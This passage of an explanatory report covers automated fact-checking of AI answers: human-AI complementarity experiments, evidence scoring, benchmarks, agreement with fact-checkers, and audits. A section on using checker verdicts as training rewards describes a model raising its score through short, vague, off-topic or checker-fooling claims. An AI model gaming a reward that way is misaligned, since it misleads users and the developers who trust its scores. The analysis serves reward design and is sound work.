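The 62% threshold may work less well on new sentences, because the researchers chose it for giving among the best results on these 1,918. Some of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also have come from practice, since the raters were gaining experience. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, and seeing the evidence no longer helped significantly. The combination reached 90.3% without any AI help for the raters.

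The AI checker was wrong on about 236 sentences. Raters did not review about 125 of these because the checker was confident in its answers. The final combination of checker and raters made about 167 errors, so roughly three-quarters of them were confident AI mistakes that better raters could not have corrected under this arrangement.

### A broader test with weaker results

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried similar ideas on eight datasets, two of them factual and the others covering subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. A majority vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the 3,957 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe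 would have been right 78.0% of the time.

The researchers could not get close to that figure. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, models, types of assistance and confidence measures. For each combination, they found the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers, but on average these rules were 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source alone. Raters were 61.7% accurate when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, and 64.5% accurate when Gemini helped by dividing the task into smaller questions.

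The table compares three kinds of help, separating cases where the AI system was right from cases where it was wrong. For Shi and colleagues, the figures for cases where Sonnet was right follow from their other results.

| Help given | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT explanation (Si and colleagues) | 61% to 87% | 49% to 35% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71% to 79% | 62% to 64% |
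| Three possible answers from Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 76% to 84% | 37% to 21% |

When the AI system was wrong, people did worse with every kind of help except the one that gave no AI verdict or suggested answer. That is a good reason to show raters evidence rather than conclusions. The three rows cover different tasks and models, though, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison does not prove the help caused the change. Their assistants also could not search the web, which may explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one factual dataset.

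The two teams probably got different results from combining verdicts because confidence predicted errors better in one experiment than in the other. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the checker's accuracy fell steeply when its confidence was low. In the broader test, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time (chance would be 50%). The researchers who ran that test had also deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for AI models. A developer should therefore test the confidence measure on the kind of claim being labelled before using it to decide which claims people review.

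### How an automated checker reaches a verdict

Automated fact-checking has three main steps: extracting claims, finding evidence and deciding whether the evidence supports each claim. An error in any step can produce a wrong verdict. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three will succeed only about 86% of the time.

An extracted claim has to keep the meaning of the original sentence. The checker can't usefully search for "She won it again in 2011" until it identifies the person and the prize. If it picks the wrong person, it may find strong evidence that doesn't apply to the claim.

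The search step often limits what a checker can do. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the top ten Wikipedia passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Adding these passages to ChatGPT's prompt raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78.0%. A web search covers more subjects than Wikipedia but also returns the unreliable sites that misled people in the search experiments.

A checker can also reach the right verdict from poor evidence, so Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, developed a way to score the evidence itself. Their program splits both the retrieved evidence and a human-made reference set into separate facts. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference set supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence covers. A second program reads the retrieved evidence and estimates the probability of the correct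 verdict. The final score averages the two parts:

score = 0.5 × [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict

Suppose a checker retrieves five facts and covers four of the eight reference facts. If the reference set supports four of the five retrieved facts, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5, so the first part of the score is 0.62. If the second program gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, the final score is 0.76.

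The second part is necessary because there may be several ways to check a claim. To refute a claim that a press statement by Anthony Fauci advised against outdoor masks, one checker might show that someone else made the statement, while another might show that it contained different advice. Either could be right even if its evidence has little in common with the reference evidence. The formula, a tool for evaluating checkers, also shows why a verdict alone is weak evidence that a checker did its job properly.

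### Test claims that are easy or hard to look up

Results vary widely between tests of how well general-purpose chatbots check claims. In *Althea* (2026), GPT-5 and Althea, a specialised checking tool, both gave the correct verdict on all ten claims from a user study. Google's AI search mode missed one and Perplexity missed two. But fact-checkers had already examined these claims, and for at least one of them the tool found the verdict from Snopes. Looking up an existing verdict is a sensible way to check a claim, but a test that can be passed this way doesn't show whether a system could check the claim itself.

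The results are worse for newer or more detailed claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, when the company tested them on ten false claims then spreading online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Some of their mistakes were probably about fine distinctions in PolitiFact's scale rather than the facts.

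Most claims in AI answers have never been individually fact-checked. A checker that scores well on famous rumours may do worse on these claims, so a developer should test it on a sample of them.

### Why agreement with fact-checkers does not show accuracy

In the later version of the study by Renault and colleagues, an older model, Grok 3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok's verdicts were therefore about as close to a fact-checker's as another fact-checker's would be, but this does not show that Grok was about as accurate as a professional.

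Suppose a misleading official source causes every fact-checker to make the same mistake on 10% of claims. On the other 90%, each independently gives the correct true-or-false verdict nine times in ten. Each fact-checker is then right on 81% of all claims, and any two agree on 84%. The table compares three AI checkers with these fact-checkers.

| AI checker | Agreement with one fact-checker | Accuracy |
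|---|---|---|
| Trusts the same source and is otherwise as careful as a fact-checker | 84% | 81% |
| Trusts the same source but makes no other mistakes | 91% | 90% |
| Is always right | 81% | 100% |

The perfect checker agrees with the fact-checkers least often and is the only one that would look worse than a human. Showing that it was better would require a stronger reference standard, such as a longer investigation of the same claims.

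The 1.4-point gap is also too small to mean much, because with 188 posts, chance alone could move Grok's figure by about seven points in either direction. An overall percentage does not show which mistakes Grok made. For training, the false positive rate on plausible false claims matters most, and an AI checker could match the professionals overall while accepting many more plausible false claims than they do.

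When the AI systems Grok and Perplexity had both rated a post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so either at least one was wrong or they read the post differently. Their disagreements are therefore useful for choosing claims to review.

Grok's reasons for a verdict are often hard to work out. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A developer could do better by requiring a checker to record the page and passage behind each verdict, as human annotators do in some datasets.

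### Using a checker's verdicts as the reward

A developer can train a language model by using an automated checker's score for each new answer as the reward. This is much cheaper than paying people to check thousands of answers, and the score depends on evidence rather than on plausibility alone. But the model can raise its score without becoming more useful by writing less, making vaguer claims, or making true claims that do not answer the question.

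Suppose a user asks for a biography of a scientist, and someone has listed 15 facts that a good answer should include. The table compares four hypothetical answers under three rewards, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Share of claims that are true | Score with a target of 20 true claims | Score with the list of 15 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 4 of them false, covering 12 listed facts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
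| 5 true claims, covering 5 listed facts | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 true but vague claims, covering 2 listed facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 20 true claims about the scientist's university, covering none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first reward gives its lowest score to the most informative answer. The second, which Wei and colleagues proposed, stops the model from raising its score by writing very little. But it counts a vague claim such as "she worked at several institutions" as much as one that names the institutions, so a model could reach the target by adding vague claims.

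The third reward keeps the formula that Wei and colleagues used but replaces recall with coverage, the share of listed facts that the answer includes. This handles all three problems, but it can be too tolerant of errors. An answer that covers all 15 facts and adds 15 false claims has a precision of 0.5 and scores 0.67, more than the short, accurate answer. A developer can give precision more weight:

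score = 1.25 × precision × coverage / (0.25 × precision + coverage)

The error-filled answer now scores 0.56 and the short one 0.71, while the informative answer still scores 0.80. How much weight precision deserves depends on the subject. Writing the list also takes work, and a model trained with a poor list would learn to leave out useful facts that the list's writer had not thought of. Developers could save money by writing lists for only some of the prompts.

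### When the checker accepts false claims

No reward formula can correct for a checker that accepts a false claim. When the checker is perfect, a penalty of nine points per false claim teaches the model to make only claims that are more than 90% likely to be true, but checker errors change this lesson to making claims that the checker is more than 90% likely to accept.

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of true claims and a share f of false ones. If a claim has probability p of being true:

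chance of acceptance = 0.95p + f(1 − p)

If f is 20%, the model gains by making a claim only when p is above about 93%, so the penalty still works. But if f is 90% for some type of claim, the chance of acceptance is above 90% for any p above zero, so the model gains even by making a claim that is almost certainly false. This could happen with claims that many unreliable websites repeat, or with claims that a checker accepts because it finds no evidence against them.

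Egashira and colleagues could tell when flawed graders stopped their models from improving, because arithmetic has exact answers. A developer who trains on historical or medical claims would see the reward rise but couldn't tell whether the model was improving unless someone independently checked a sample.

One protection is to treat "no evidence found" as a separate verdict that earns no points. This stops the model from gaining by claiming things that nobody can check, although it also discourages true claims about obscure subjects. Another is to score the answers with a second checker that uses different sources. Its verdicts should not enter the reward, because if they did, the model could learn to satisfy both checkers. If the first checker's scores rise while the second's do not, people should examine the answers before training continues.

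### Sources, thresholds and audits

People still make several of the most important decisions in an automated fact-checking system, including which sources the checker may rely on and what it should do when good sources conflict. If the list of sources is too narrow, the checker may reject true claims that only specialist or foreign sources cover.

People also set the threshold for human review. In the data from Jain and colleagues, a threshold of 62% sent 280 sentences to raters, while 75% would have sent 611. The higher threshold would more than double the raters' work, without improving accuracy if the checker was already better than the raters on the additional sentences. The best threshold changes as the checker or the raters improve. It should also depend on the subject, because a false claim about a drug dose can do more harm than one about a film.

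Audits have to include the checker's confident verdicts, about 8% of which were wrong in the Google DeepMind experiment. Someone who carefully checked 200 of them at random would expect to find about 15 errors and could estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. That would be enough to notice a large rise during training, though not a small one. The auditors should reach their own verdicts before seeing the checker's, since people tend to follow a confident AI system even when it is wrong.

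Automated checkers also depend on people outside the developer's company who investigate claims and publish what they find. Research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by the news site Indicator, found that volunteers were less active on Community Notes in the three months after Grok launched on X. The comparison relied on an estimate of what would have happened without Grok, so other changes at X may have contributed. AI systems have since begun writing notes, and their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. If people publish fewer checks, AI checkers will have less independent evidence to find.
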